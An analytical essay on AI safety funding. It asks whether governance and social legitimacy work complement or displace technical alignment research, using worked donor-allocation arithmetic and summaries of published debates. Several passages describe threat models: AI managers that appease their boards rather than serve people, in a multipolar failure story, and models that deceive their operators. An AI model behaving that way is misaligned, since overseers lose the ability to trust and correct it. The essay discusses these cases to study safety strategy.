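# Do AI Governance and Social Legitimacy Work Complement or Displace Technical AI Safety Research?

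## What the two kinds of work are, and what complement and substitute mean

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend or because people misuse them. Part of this effort is technical AI safety research, which studies the systems themselves in order to make them behave as intended or to detect when they do not. Another part is AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards, institutions, agreements and company rules that determine how people build and use AI. People who want AI to be safe disagree about how the two relate. Some think technical research will achieve nothing unless the public accepts the institutions that apply it. Others think governance work is speculative and uses up money and people that concrete research needs.

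The disagreement arises, for example, when a donor has to divide a fixed sum between an alignment laboratory and a policy institute. The laboratory's researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended. The institute's staff study rules for AI companies and try to get some of them enacted. One adviser tells the donor that companies will ignore the laboratory's methods until a law requires their use. Another replies that no law can require a method that nobody has invented. Both advisers may well be right, but their arguments don't tell the donor how much to give to each.

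*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), urges donors to move their gifts from research nonprofits to political advocacy. The post has only praise for the research groups it names, but argues that research already has plenty of money, so the next dollar does more in advocacy. Judging this kind of argument requires a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

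### Technical research, governance research and advocacy

CeSIA's *Governance Foundations* draws the textbook contrast between building reliable and aligned systems and developing the rules, policies and institutions around them. Dafoe (2022), in the Oxford handbook's opening chapter, *AI Governance*, notes that people sometimes describe AI safety as the control problem, which is how human intention can control what an advanced AI does. Part of that is the alignment problem, which is how to build AI agents whose goals are their human principal's intentions. Technical safety research includes training methods that stop a chatbot from helping to make a weapon and tests that catch a model deceiving its operators.

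Dafoe uses "AI governance" descriptively for the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and normatively for the aspiration that these should lead to good decisions. He adds that governance consists of much more than the acts of governments, so a company's internal rule about when to release a model counts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. This definition includes some engineering, called technical AI governance, which aims to make governance possible through such things as tests, audits and ways to verify compliance. The paper distinguishes this work from safety research because it does not aim directly at safer systems.

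Governance work includes research, which tries to find out which policies are good, and advocacy, which tries to get a policy adopted. American tax categories don't match this distinction, which can be confusing. Ordinary charities, listed under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, can offer donors a deduction but may do only limited lobbying, while groups under section 501(c)(4) may lobby freely but cannot offer the deduction. In the discussion beneath *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a reader objects that several advocacy groups are ordinary charities, so the distinction that matters is between research and advocacy. The post's author agrees. The policy institute in the example does both research and advocacy, and the donor has reason to value them separately, since skilful advocacy for a bad policy does harm that a mediocre research paper does not.

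The value of governance research is also hard to measure. In *AI governance*, an essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2020) estimates that perhaps 80 percent of it lies outside the written answers the research produces. He attributes that share to expertise, contacts, credibility and a supply of trained people who can advise when decisions have to be made. He compares the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, which depended on bargains, personalities and technical details that no one could have foreseen. He thinks a blueprint for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, would almost certainly fail, but that the people who tried to write it would be better prepared. This is a reasonable defence of planning, but it is also close to what critics have in mind when they call governance work speculative, because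 donors cannot easily check whether the work they fund has made anyone better prepared.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Social legitimacy is acceptance by the people affected that those who build, deploy or control AI have the right to do so. This is legitimacy in the sociological sense, which owes most to Max Weber and in which an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe it is. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if it has the right to rule, or at least a justification for its power, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the two senses and describes several rival accounts of what gives an authority the right to rule. John Locke thought it required consent. Joseph Raz argued that an authority has the right if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than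 by relying on their own judgement.

A national AI regulator might reliably keep dangerous systems off the market even though most citizens distrust it. On Raz's account, its competence gives it at least a claim to obedience, but it has no legitimacy in the sociological sense until those citizens change their minds. The reverse can also happen, when the public accepts a regulator that has quietly come to serve the industry.

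Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies the sociological sense to AI. People who work on alignment want to know whether a system has the right objectives and behaves safely, while people concerned with legitimacy ask what right anyone had to set those objectives and whether those who live under the system accept that authority. A system could meet one of these standards and fail the other. Abiri credits his definition, widespread belief that power is rightful, to the political theorist David Beetham. Beetham, however, required more than belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that power over people is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs". A government that deceives its citizens about what it does might be legitimate by Weber's definition but not by Beetham's.

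The claim that technical safety fails without legitimacy is causal, so it requires the sociological sense of legitimacy, which is whether people accept an institution. The claim is that people who reject an institution will refuse, obstruct or repeal what it does, and we can observe whether they do. Surveys can't settle whether people ought to accept the institution. Donors can't buy acceptance directly, but they can fund governance work, such as public hearings or the design of a fairer regulator, which may or may not lead to acceptance.

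### The cross-difference test

Two kinds of work are complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other, and substitutes if each is worth less when there is more of the other. To make this exact, let V(T, G) be the value, in safety, of an amount T of technical work together with an amount G of governance work. Pick a low and a high level of each, T₁ < T₂ and G₁ < G₂, and compute

[V(T₂, G₂) − V(T₁, G₂)] − [V(T₂, G₁) − V(T₁, G₁)].

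The left-hand bracket is the gain from extra technical work when governance is high, and the right-hand bracket is the gain from the same extra work when governance is low. Over that range, the two kinds of work are complements if the difference is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If it is zero, the value of each doesn't depend on the other.

Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, attribute this conception to the economist Edgeworth. They contrast it with the more common one from price theory, on which two inputs are complements if a rise in the price of one lowers the use of the other. Edgeworth's version suits the present case better. It needs no prices, and it does not require either quantity to come in small units, so it still applies when the choice is simply whether a country has a licensing law. The relation is also symmetric: if more governance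 raises the value of extra technical work, then more technical work raises the value of extra governance by the same amount. (Milgrom and Roberts let a difference of zero count as complementarity. Ordinary usage expects an actual gain.)

Stronger governance can raise or lower the value of the same improvement in technical research, depending on whether safety requires both to succeed or only one. Suppose, as an invented example, that technical research has a 20 percent chance of success, governance has its own independent chance, and a donor can raise the chance for research to 40 percent. If safety requires both, the improvement adds 2 percentage points of safety when governance has a 10 percent chance of success and 10 points when it has a 50 percent chance. If either is enough, the improvement adds 18 points when governance has a 10 percent chance and 10 points when it has a 50 percent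 chance.

Dafoe, in the Future of Humanity Institute essay, thinks governance and technical safety work can be substitutes in some cases and complements in others. They are substitutes when progress in managing competition between AI developers lowers the burden on technical safety, or vice versa. Better technical means of verification could also make international coordination easier, in which case the two are complements.

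Strong complements are also hard to judge one at a time. Milgrom and Roberts point out that two changes may each do harm alone but help when made together. They offer this as one reason why attempts to import single elements of Japanese business practice so often disappointed. A donor who funded only the laboratory one year and then only the institute, and saw little result either time, might wrongly give up on both.

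### One budget

The donor cannot tell from any of this how to split the money. Two kinds of work can be complements in their results and still compete for one budget. Complementarity is about how much safety given amounts of work produce, but the donor has only 100 units to give. So T + G = 100, and each unit for the institute is a unit that the laboratory does not get.

Two formulas with invented numbers illustrate the complementarity test. In the first, safety is T^0.7 × G^0.3, where T is technical work and G is governance. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and Milgrom and Roberts list it among those that pass the test. Raising T from 50 to 60 adds about 4.2 to safety when G is 10 and about 6.4 when G is 40. In the second formula, safety is 0.7T + 0.3G. Raising T by 10 then adds 7 at any level of G, so the cross-difference is zero.

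| Technical / governance | T^0.7 × G^0.3 | 0.7T + 0.3G |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 90 / 10 | 46.6 | 66 |
| 70 / 30 | 54.3 | 58 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 / 70 | 38.7 | 42 |

If the two quantities multiply, some governance spending helps a great deal and too much hurts. The best split is 70/30. If they simply add, every unit that the donor moves from the laboratory to the institute loses 0.4, and the laboratory should get everything. (The multiplied formula is extreme in one respect, since it makes technical work worthless without any governance at all. A sceptic about governance could fairly reject it on that ground, or reply that existing law and company practice already supply some G.)

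Someone can therefore believe that governance and technical research are complements and still oppose a shift from 70/30 to 50/50. Someone else can believe that technical research matters more, as both formulas assume, but want the next grant to go to governance because the current split is 90/10.

Two kinds of work can be substitutes without giving a donor a reason to prefer either one. Suppose safety depends only on the total amount of work, say as the square root of T + G, where T is technical work and G is governance work. Extra technical work then adds less safety when there is more governance work, so the two are substitutes. Yet every split of 100 units between them gives the same safety level, 10.

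The donor should be guided by marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, rather than the value of all the work so far. Under the multiplied formula, one more unit at 90/10 is worth about 1.4 in governance and about 0.36 in technical research. At 50/50 it is worth about 0.3 in governance and 0.7 in technical research. The unit also has to be one that nobody else would have supplied. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, warns that funding safety work may achieve little if AI companies have commercial reasons to do that work anyway. Marginal value also depends on the binding constraint, the resource whose shortage currently limits output. Adding more of any other resource does little. For example, a laboratory that has money but no one suitable to hire will not produce much more research with another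 grant.

Displacement is the loss of one kind of work because money, people or attention went to the other. Starting again from 90/10 under the multiplied formula, the effect of giving governance 20 more units depends on where the money comes from. If the money is new, the result is 90/30 and safety rises from 46.6 to 64.7. If it comes out of the laboratory's share, the result is 70/30 and safety rises only to 54.3. The shift still improves safety, but displacement makes the gain about 10 units smaller.

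The alignment tax, a term often used in these arguments, is the extra cost or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with the best unsafe one. In the Future of Humanity Institute essay, Dafoe describes how intense competition turns any such tradeoff into a reason to cut corners. Researchers can try to reduce the tax, and governments can try to make companies accept it, so each kind of work might partly make up for a shortage of the other.

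Researchers cannot measure V(T, G) directly, but they can investigate the questions its shape depends on. One is whether AI companies adopt safety methods without outside pressure. If they do, technical work is useful even where governance is weak, and the case for it is stronger. Another is whether public rejection has stopped technologies that experts judged safe. If this has happened often, a technical success could go unused because the public does not accept it. A third is what each kind of work supplies to the other. For example, technical research might produce a test that a regulator can use, and a law might give researchers access to a company's models that they could not otherwise get. It also matters how funders have divided their money so far, because the value of adding more of either kind of work depends on the existing split. The last question is whether growth in governance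 work took money, people or attention from technical research, or drew on donors and lawyers who would never have contributed to technical research.

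## The case that technical safety fails without social legitimacy

Some supporters of governance work argue that technical safety research, however good, will fail without social legitimacy. They give at least four arguments for this, which they often treat as one. The arguments concern who uses a safety technique, who has the right to decide what counts as safe, whether the public accepts the result, and how long the work has to continue. Each has its own premises, so a reader may well accept one and reject the others.

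The arguments also differ in how much they would prove. Legitimacy is necessary if technical work achieves nothing without it, just as the multiplied formula gave no safety when governance was zero. If technical work achieves something without legitimacy and more with it, legitimacy is useful but not necessary. The claim that technical safety *fails* without legitimacy means that legitimacy is necessary. An argument may also show that safety needs rules without settling whether people must accept them, since a distrusted regulator can still do its job.

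### Who uses a safety technique, and for what

Most safety techniques make an AI system more useful to whoever controls it. Training a model to follow its user's intentions also makes it more helpful to a user who wants code for a dangerous AI system. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps developers find hidden faults, but also build stronger models sooner. A truthful model gives true answers even to people with bad intentions. Since customers pay for products that do what they want, progress in alignment tends to speed up the whole industry.

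The argument from application therefore has three premises: a safety technique adds to the power of those who hold it, some of them will use that power harmfully or recklessly, and nothing in the technique prevents this. If these are true, no area of technical research is certain to help, including safety research, so researchers who want to do good have to think about who will receive their work.

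The research can still be useful before institutions improve, since a technique that helps careful developers a lot and careless ones a little may do good on balance. Its value depends largely on which danger one has in mind. If the worst outcome is a powerful system that nobody can control, almost any advance in control is welcome, because hardly any human misuse could be as bad. But if the worst outcome is the wrong people controlling such a system, the same advance might help them do it.

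The argument shows that good use is necessary, which is close to a truism, but not that good use requires public acceptance. A company could keep a risky technique secret, or a distrusted government could restrict it to licensed laboratories, and the public might never hear of it.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, worries that alignment research mostly studies one person and one AI system, while the actual danger will come from many people and many systems interacting. He scored each of ten research areas out of ten for how much it helps existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective.

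| Research area | What it studies | People / AI systems | Help | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | none / one | 1 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and decisions | none / one | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training systems that interact | none / many | 2 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what a person wants | one / one | 1 | 1 |
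| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage | one / one | 4 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | one / one | 6 | 4 |
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a model | one / one | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | Equitable treatment of different people | many / one | 6 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Combining many people's preferences | many / one | 7 | 5 |
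| Accountability | Holding systems and their makers to account | many / many | 8 | 7 |

Research areas that involve no people average 2 for helpfulness, those that involve one person average 4.75, and those that involve many people average 7. Robustness scores low partly because companies need reliable systems before they can sell anything, so it already attracts plenty of commercial interest. The scores are open to dispute, and one reader who scored the same areas by intuition gave preference learning 8 and fairness 2.

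Critch thinks technical research helps mainly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society, such as pressure for it to be fair or not to cause extinction. Legislators rarely require what looks impossible, and a large company can plausibly say that nobody could comply with a demand if the methods needed to meet it are ten years of research away. That claim is harder to defend once computer scientists have published the methods. Researchers can therefore look ahead ten to thirty years, guess what society will ask for, and start on solutions, provided that they don't exaggerate how complete the solutions are.

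"Legitimizing" here means showing that a demand is reasonable, which has little to do with whether the public accepts an institution. The technical work also comes first and makes the law possible. This is a good reason to consider politics when choosing technical projects, but not a reason to postpone them until the public trusts institutions.

### Who has the right to choose the values and the risks

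Suppose a laboratory builds a filter to stop an AI system from answering dangerous questions about viruses. Each month the system receives 1,000 dangerous questions and a million harmless ones from students and doctors. On a strict setting, the filter misses 10 dangerous questions and wrongly refuses 50,000 harmless ones. On a lenient setting, it misses 100 and wrongly refuses 5,000. Engineers can measure these rates and perhaps improve all of them, but the measurements don't determine which setting is safe enough, because someone has to decide how many harmless questions may be refused to block one more dangerous one.

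The argument from authority generalises from cases like this. Making AI safe involves choices about which harms count, how much risk is tolerable and who should bear it. Technical evidence informs these choices but doesn't settle them. The people who build AI have no special right to make these choices for everyone else, so their decisions lack authority until a process that includes the people affected grants it.

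In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, call the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and say that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes this approach as considering an AI system's risks in the context of the larger social systems to which it belongs. Lazar and Nelson were writing when governments and companies were putting money into AI safety. The British government had just invested £100 million in a taskforce on large AI models, while large companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

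That criticism applies to narrow technical work and leaves plenty of room for broader technical work. After a workshop on the same theme, Stanford Ethics in Society reported Lazar's view that the best hope for setting goals such as safety is to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. Another participant, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, suggested that outsiders need to know more about how companies develop their models before anyone can tell where public involvement would do the most good.

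*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the stronger claim that any technological system is inherently political and needs continuing citizen participation "to ensure its safety for all stakeholders". The paper proposes channels for dissent before, during and after the choice of values.

The claim that safety needs participation can mean two things. The first is that citizens notice harms that engineers miss. Participation is then a valuable source of information, but engineers could get some of the same information from surveys, complaints or trials. The second is that a system is safe *for someone* only if it meets that person's own standards of acceptable risk. Participation then becomes necessary more or less by definition, but the argument will not persuade a researcher who uses "safe" more narrowly, for example to mean a low chance that the system kills anyone.

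Human extinction also fits the argument poorly, because people hardly need to deliberate about whether they want it. Critch remarks that discussions of AI ethics often turn into debates about edge cases when people could be working together on what they agree about, and that widely shared principles are easier to enforce. Still, agreeing that extinction is bad doesn't settle how much risk of it to accept for a cure for cancer or a company's profits, and AI developers currently make that choice for everyone.

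The argument from authority seems to me the most persuasive of the four as moral philosophy, but it is the least relevant to whether technical safety will fail. It concerns normative legitimacy, meaning the right to decide. Developers who lack that right would wrong the people they failed to consult, but they might still choose the strict filter setting, run it well and prevent a pandemic.

### Whether the public accepts the result

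Abiri's argument is a prediction about how people behave, unlike the argument from authority. He thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, and he cites social media as a precedent. The platforms let far more people publish and organise, and they distributed speech faster and more widely than older media could. The public still came to ask why a handful of companies should make the rules for so much of its conversation. In Abiri's account, the companies then faced a real risk of losing their audiences and being regulated more heavily. He includes search engines too, because they influence what people are likely to learn about matters such as voting and public health, although nobody chose them for that role.

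Some companies tried to win acceptance by imitating courts. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri grants that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary. But they cannot justify Meta's power over so much public speech, and he expects AI companies that write "constitutions" for their own models to face the same problem.

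His remedy has three principles. Integration means making the rules for AI through institutions that a country's people already expect to make rules, such as a legislature, an agency or a supervised professional body. Familiarity means presenting the rules and reasons in forms that people already know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook with a record of every change. Contestation means that a person who objects to an AI system's decision can get a credible second look. They can find out how to challenge the decision, get an impartial review by a published deadline, and receive a remedy if the challenge succeeds.

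This argument about safety needs three steps. People may reject AI that works well because they don't accept the authority behind it, those who reject it resist, and their resistance makes the world less safe. Social media offers only moderate support for the first step, because many critics complained about what the platforms did, including spreading abuse and falsehood, as well as about who was in charge. Distributing content widely and quickly doesn't make a platform safe, so the public may partly have been rejecting poor performance. On the second step, people did resist, but the largest platforms stayed in business and kept most of their users.

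The third step is where the argument most needs help. If people reject a safe AI system and use nothing in its place, they lose its benefits but are in no more danger than before. Rejection makes them less safe only if they turn to something worse, or if what they reject is the safety measure. Both could easily happen. Users who regard a company's filters as censorship may switch to a model that has none, and voters who resent a regulator may elect a government that abolishes its testing rules. In cases like these a technical success goes to waste for want of acceptance. (How often anything similar has happened to other technologies, such as nuclear power, is a question for the historical record.)

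People can also accept a policy or an AI system for the wrong reasons. Abiri cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that the outward forms of legality made even online censorship seem more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment, such as giving people a say, had a larger effect. Abiri also warns that companies can gain deference through review boards and training programmes that change little in practice. A donor who funds only efforts to win public acceptance might therefore help an unsafe AI system gain acceptance.

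Abiri calls his claim modest. He thinks voluntary compliance and durable policy depend on recognition, but that law cannot create trust or replace safety. That makes legitimacy useful to technical safety, perhaps very useful, but necessary only for safety measures that the public can refuse. A method for detecting deception inside a model, for example, works in the laboratory whether or not the public approves.

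### A task with no finish line

Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, objects to the idea of a single critical moment at which humanity either secures a safe future or loses it. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition keeps the technology to itself or it spreads. Casper thinks a lasting monopoly is unlikely. Nuclear weapons might have let one country control the world in the 1940s, but no country managed it. If the technology spreads, some of its owners will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and well-aligned systems will do what those owners want. Alignment is therefore sufficient for safety only if the people in control are reliably responsible and the combined effects of many systems don't cause a disaster.

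Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have more or less solved the alignment problem. Reactors produce energy and warheads destroy cities when the people in control want them to. But the world is still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons, and will be for as long as the weapons exist. He wants the AI safety community to make government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness its core priorities.

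Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, reaches a similar view from the economics of safety. Keeping people involved in an AI system's decisions sacrifices speed, and the sacrifice grows as systems get faster. A team that discusses its results before acting may take weeks, while a system that acts on its own results may take milliseconds. A careful developer makes this sacrifice repeatedly, which is one reason Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax". It suggests that a developer can pay once and then own an aligned system.

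The benefits of care, on the other hand, go to everybody. A developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would keep the money and share the risk with the rest of humanity. Krueger thinks progress in alignment can even make matters worse for a time, in what he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that behaves badly, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. This goes further than the point about misuse because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. In terms of the cross-difference test, extra technical work could have negative value when governance is weak and positive value when it is strong.

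Small risks also add up. If developers took Krueger's one-in-a-million gamble a million times, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent. Critch calculates that to be just 55 percent sure that a million operations will all go well, one has to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each. Evidence that the first thousand operations were safe in a controlled setting may not apply to later ones if the setting keeps changing.

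I think Casper and Krueger show that safety needs institutions that keep working for a long time. The case for legitimacy also needs the premise that institutions don't last unless people accept them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator the public resents has a 5 percent chance of being abolished each year, while one the public accepts has a 1 percent chance. After 30 years, the resented regulator has about a 21 percent chance of still existing, and the accepted one about a 74 percent chance. This is the best case for legitimacy that the four arguments together support, because it explains why acceptance might matter a great deal for safety even if a disliked rule works well this year.

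This still doesn't show that legitimacy is necessary, because fear and self-interest can also keep an institution going. Many governments have long complained that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favours the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, but nearly all of them have stayed in it because they would be worse off if they left.

### What alignment researchers answered

The most detailed reply to Casper came from someone who works mainly on technical alignment, who thought hardly anyone in the field believes technical success would be sufficient and asked whom Casper was arguing against. Nearly every alignment researcher this person could think of also talks about governance and competitive races to the bottom. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* independently supports this claim. Its writer, who works on alignment and expects that people can solve at least one version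 of it, wonders whether to keep helping before knowing what the consequences would be. The writer tentatively concludes that humanity could survive, but not indefinitely, in a world where a handful of governments each control a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people).

The researcher also argued that technical safety work can be necessary even if it is insufficient. To avoid extinction, in the researcher's view, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both discover adequate safety practices and ensure that everyone who matters follows them. The researcher drew a comparison with biosafety, where a laboratory's weak precautions in handling dangerous viruses don't mean that inventing strong ones was a waste of time. Some people should develop the precautions and make them cheap, others should campaign for their use, and others should argue against doing the riskiest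 research at all. The researcher complained that Casper wrote as if each of these jobs came at the expense of the others.

Casper answered that he judged the community by what it does, and that large parts of it act as though alignment were enough. He was criticizing the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thought gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified, but he did not want alignment research to stop. He also said that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment, whereas the alignment researcher expects future AI to be much harder to align than present systems. This is probably their underlying disagreement. If Casper is right, further technical work adds little, and the case for institutions is strong even without the argument from legitimacy. The researcher suggested that Casper should have written one post saying that alignment is easy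 and another saying that governance is behind.

People can agree that both kinds of work are necessary and still disagree about where the next donation should go. The researcher could keep every premise and still agree with Casper about the next grant, if safety practices are less likely to be adopted than discovered and the odds of adoption are no harder to improve.

Another reader objected to the word "neverending". This reader argued that once AI systems are far more capable than people, they (or the people they assist) will be able to solve most of the coordination problems that now look difficult. On this view, the crucial period will last a few decades at most, and much of the work in it is highly technical, such as making sure that whatever succeeds present-day humanity shares its preferences. Casper suspected that this view relied on a small group taking over the world, but the reader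 denied that it did.

A shorter deadline weakens the argument from permanence, but the argument still holds. With the invented figures used above, the resented regulator has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years and the accepted one about 90 percent. Acceptance therefore raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points over ten years, compared with 53 over thirty. Ten years would still be long enough for several elections. The reader's assumption that intelligence will end political conflict is also doubtful, since people who understand each other perfectly can still want incompatible things.

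### Which work is worth more at the margin

On 31 March 2021 Critch published another post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which led to a long argument about whether alignment was the most valuable thing to work on. In its story, companies hand over more and more of their management to AI because those that wait for human approval lose business. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them, and industry eventually uses up the land, water and oxygen that people need to live.

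An alignment researcher replied that the AI managers in the story seem to be misaligned in the ordinary way. A manager that served its shareholders would explain to the board what was happening, and would work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. On this view, aligning each system with its own users would prevent the disaster. Critch answered that the managers are doing what their boards asked. Each board has asked its manager to go faster because rival boards have done the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement.

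He accepted, however, that the story requires both alignment and coordination to fail, and that it would stop being plausible if people fixed either one. This makes the two kinds of work substitutes, since success in either is enough. But he also described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment. Solving that problem requires people to be good at both, which makes the two kinds of work complements. Which description fits depends on whether cooperation is a backup in case alignment fails or the means by which companies come to use alignment research at all.

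The participants disagreed less about marginal value than the length of their argument suggests. One guessed that, all else equal, an hour of a technical researcher's time would do more good if spent on getting AI systems to try to do what their users want than on coordination, but thought this mattered less than which subject the researcher found more interesting. Critch agreed emphatically. He said he was not telling anyone to give up alignment, but objected that almost everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation. A critic pointed out that he had also advised deep-thinking researchers, at the margin, against making alignment cheaper or better, which seems close to telling them to stop working on it.

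They still disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch thinks companies wait until a system is reliable enough for their own purposes and then release it, so better alignment research mostly brings the release forward. His opponent thinks companies trade reliability against capability, so research that makes alignment easier leads them to choose safer systems. They left the question open, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of the evidence about companies' plans.

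## The case that technical research should come first

If companies choose safer systems whenever safety gets cheaper, as Critch's opponent believed, donors have a good reason to fund technical research first and leave laws for later. A blunter version of this view is that governance spending is speculative and displaces concrete research. Hardly anyone defends the whole blunt version in print, so the full argument is reconstructed here from five claims that different people defend separately. Some of those people would reject the conclusion.

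People who would put technical research first argue that governments cannot require a safety method that does not exist, and that companies adopt cheap methods without outside pressure. They also argue that too few able people work on the technical problem, that feedback on governance work is slow and uncertain, and that early rules may lock in the wrong target.

Technical research could come first in time or in the budget. If no law can require a method that doesn't exist yet, researchers have to find the method before legislators can do much with it. That determines the order of the work but not how to divide the budget, since a policy institute that starts later may still need a great deal of money. The claim about scarce researchers, however, is directly about where the next dollar should go.

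### No law can require a missing method

The fullest defence of the first claim comes from an online debate in which a sceptic about government put 60 to 75 percent confidence in it. The sceptic thought that governments can help only after researchers have solved the core problems of alignment, and that before then they are more likely to do harm. The premise is that officials act sensibly only when everybody knows a clear standard for telling good systems from bad ones. In a field where the experts disagree, officials cannot tell a promising research programme from one that merely calls itself AI safety. A frightened legislature will write a compromise that puts obstacles more or less at random in front of the engineers working on the problem. (The sceptic made an exception for DARPA and IARPA, two American agencies that fund many risky projects and cancel most of them.)

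On this view, ordinary policy matters a great deal only if three conditions hold together: many developers advance side by side rather than one leaping far ahead, there is an alignment method that everybody knows works, and that method costs more than cutting corners. Governments should then tax or ban unaligned systems, much as they might tax pollution. But if one company leaps ahead, its engineers will understand the situation better than any official. If no method works, governments have no aligned systems to permit and can only ban advanced AI. If the method costs nothing extra, companies will use it anyway.

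Requiring three conditions to hold can quickly make policy look unimportant. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, all three hold in one case out of eight. If each has an 80 percent chance, all three hold about half the time.

The sceptic's opponent in the debate argued that governments could do plenty sooner. Experts could advise them on which research to fund. A government could itself build the aligned version of an AI system and bear the extra cost, because it has far more resources than a company. And judging whether a system is safe seems easier than making it safe, so a regulator could err on the side of caution. The sceptic answered that a compulsory safety review is security theatre unless somebody knows how to carry one out.

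That is fair about reviews, but many useful rules don't depend on an alignment method. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for a large American foundation and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, listed 12 goals for US policy that he tentatively favoured. They include protecting advanced models from theft, tracking the most powerful chips, reporting certain accidents to a regulator, and fitting large computing clusters with a power switch that works without a network. A government could require all of these before alignment is solved. The sceptic's premise is true of laws that prescribe an alignment method, but much weaker for laws that gather information or make it possible to shut systems down.

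### Companies adopt what is cheap

AI companies have their own reasons to want safe products. Customers prefer them, several companies already fund alignment research, and, as one supporter of technical work pointed out, shareholders can't benefit from a company if they are extinct. This supporter expected companies to use any solution with a low enough alignment tax, so developing such solutions seemed more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry that will be raising hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the other person in the exchange, who wants donors to fund more political advocacy, agreed that industry will adopt most good technical ideas soon after they are invented. That person objected instead to governance research, which seemed less useful than advocacy.

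If both are right, invention is the bottleneck. This assumes that a method is cheap compared with the losses it saves *the company*, which may be a small part of the losses it saves everyone. Suppose a method costs a company $10 million and prevents expected losses of $100 million. If $20 million of those losses would fall on the company, it will adopt the method without being told. If only $5 million would, the company saves money by leaving the method out, but society as a whole loses $90 million. More invention helps in the second case only if it brings the cost below $5 million. A law can also help by putting more of the loss on the company. Muehlhauser's list includes one such change, clearer liability for AI developers, which might lead the company to adopt the method.

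The claim also brings back the worry that donors may pay for work that companies would have done anyway, since a company with good reasons to adopt safety methods usually has good reasons to invent them too. One alignment researcher, who disagreed with Critch about which problems most need attention, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10 percent if nobody makes a special effort for the sake of the long-term future. The researcher didn't put it higher mainly because they thought ordinary incentives were strong.

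A gift to the laboratory makes more sense for methods that are cheap to use but unrewarding to invent, such as a basic result that every competitor can copy. The inventor of such a result bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. We can learn how many safety methods are like this only from what companies have actually done, not from the theory of incentives.

### Too few people on the problem

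In 2023 a writer who thought alignment was solvable complained that almost nobody was seriously trying to solve it. By a generous count, the world had about 300 full-time alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. At OpenAI, a leading AI company, about seven of roughly 400 employees were on the team working to align systems more capable than people.

The writer also thought most of the 300 were working on the wrong things. Companies at the time relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. It worked fairly well on the models of 2023. But raters cannot reliably judge work they don't understand, such as a business plan so complicated that nobody can tell whether it breaks the law. Much of the remaining research was theory with little connection to real models. The writer argued that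 little progress under these conditions is almost no evidence of how hard the problem is.

This supports the case against governance spending only if more people and money would produce more progress, and governance work is part of what keeps them away from alignment research. The writer did not blame governance. OpenAI seemed keen to hire alignment researchers but could find few good ones. The writer proposed billion-dollar research efforts on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. Somebody has to persuade a government to pay for a programme like that, which is governance work. Muehlhauser's 12 goals include public money for alignment research, but he warns that loosely specified funding could widen the gap between what AI can do and what safety methods can handle.

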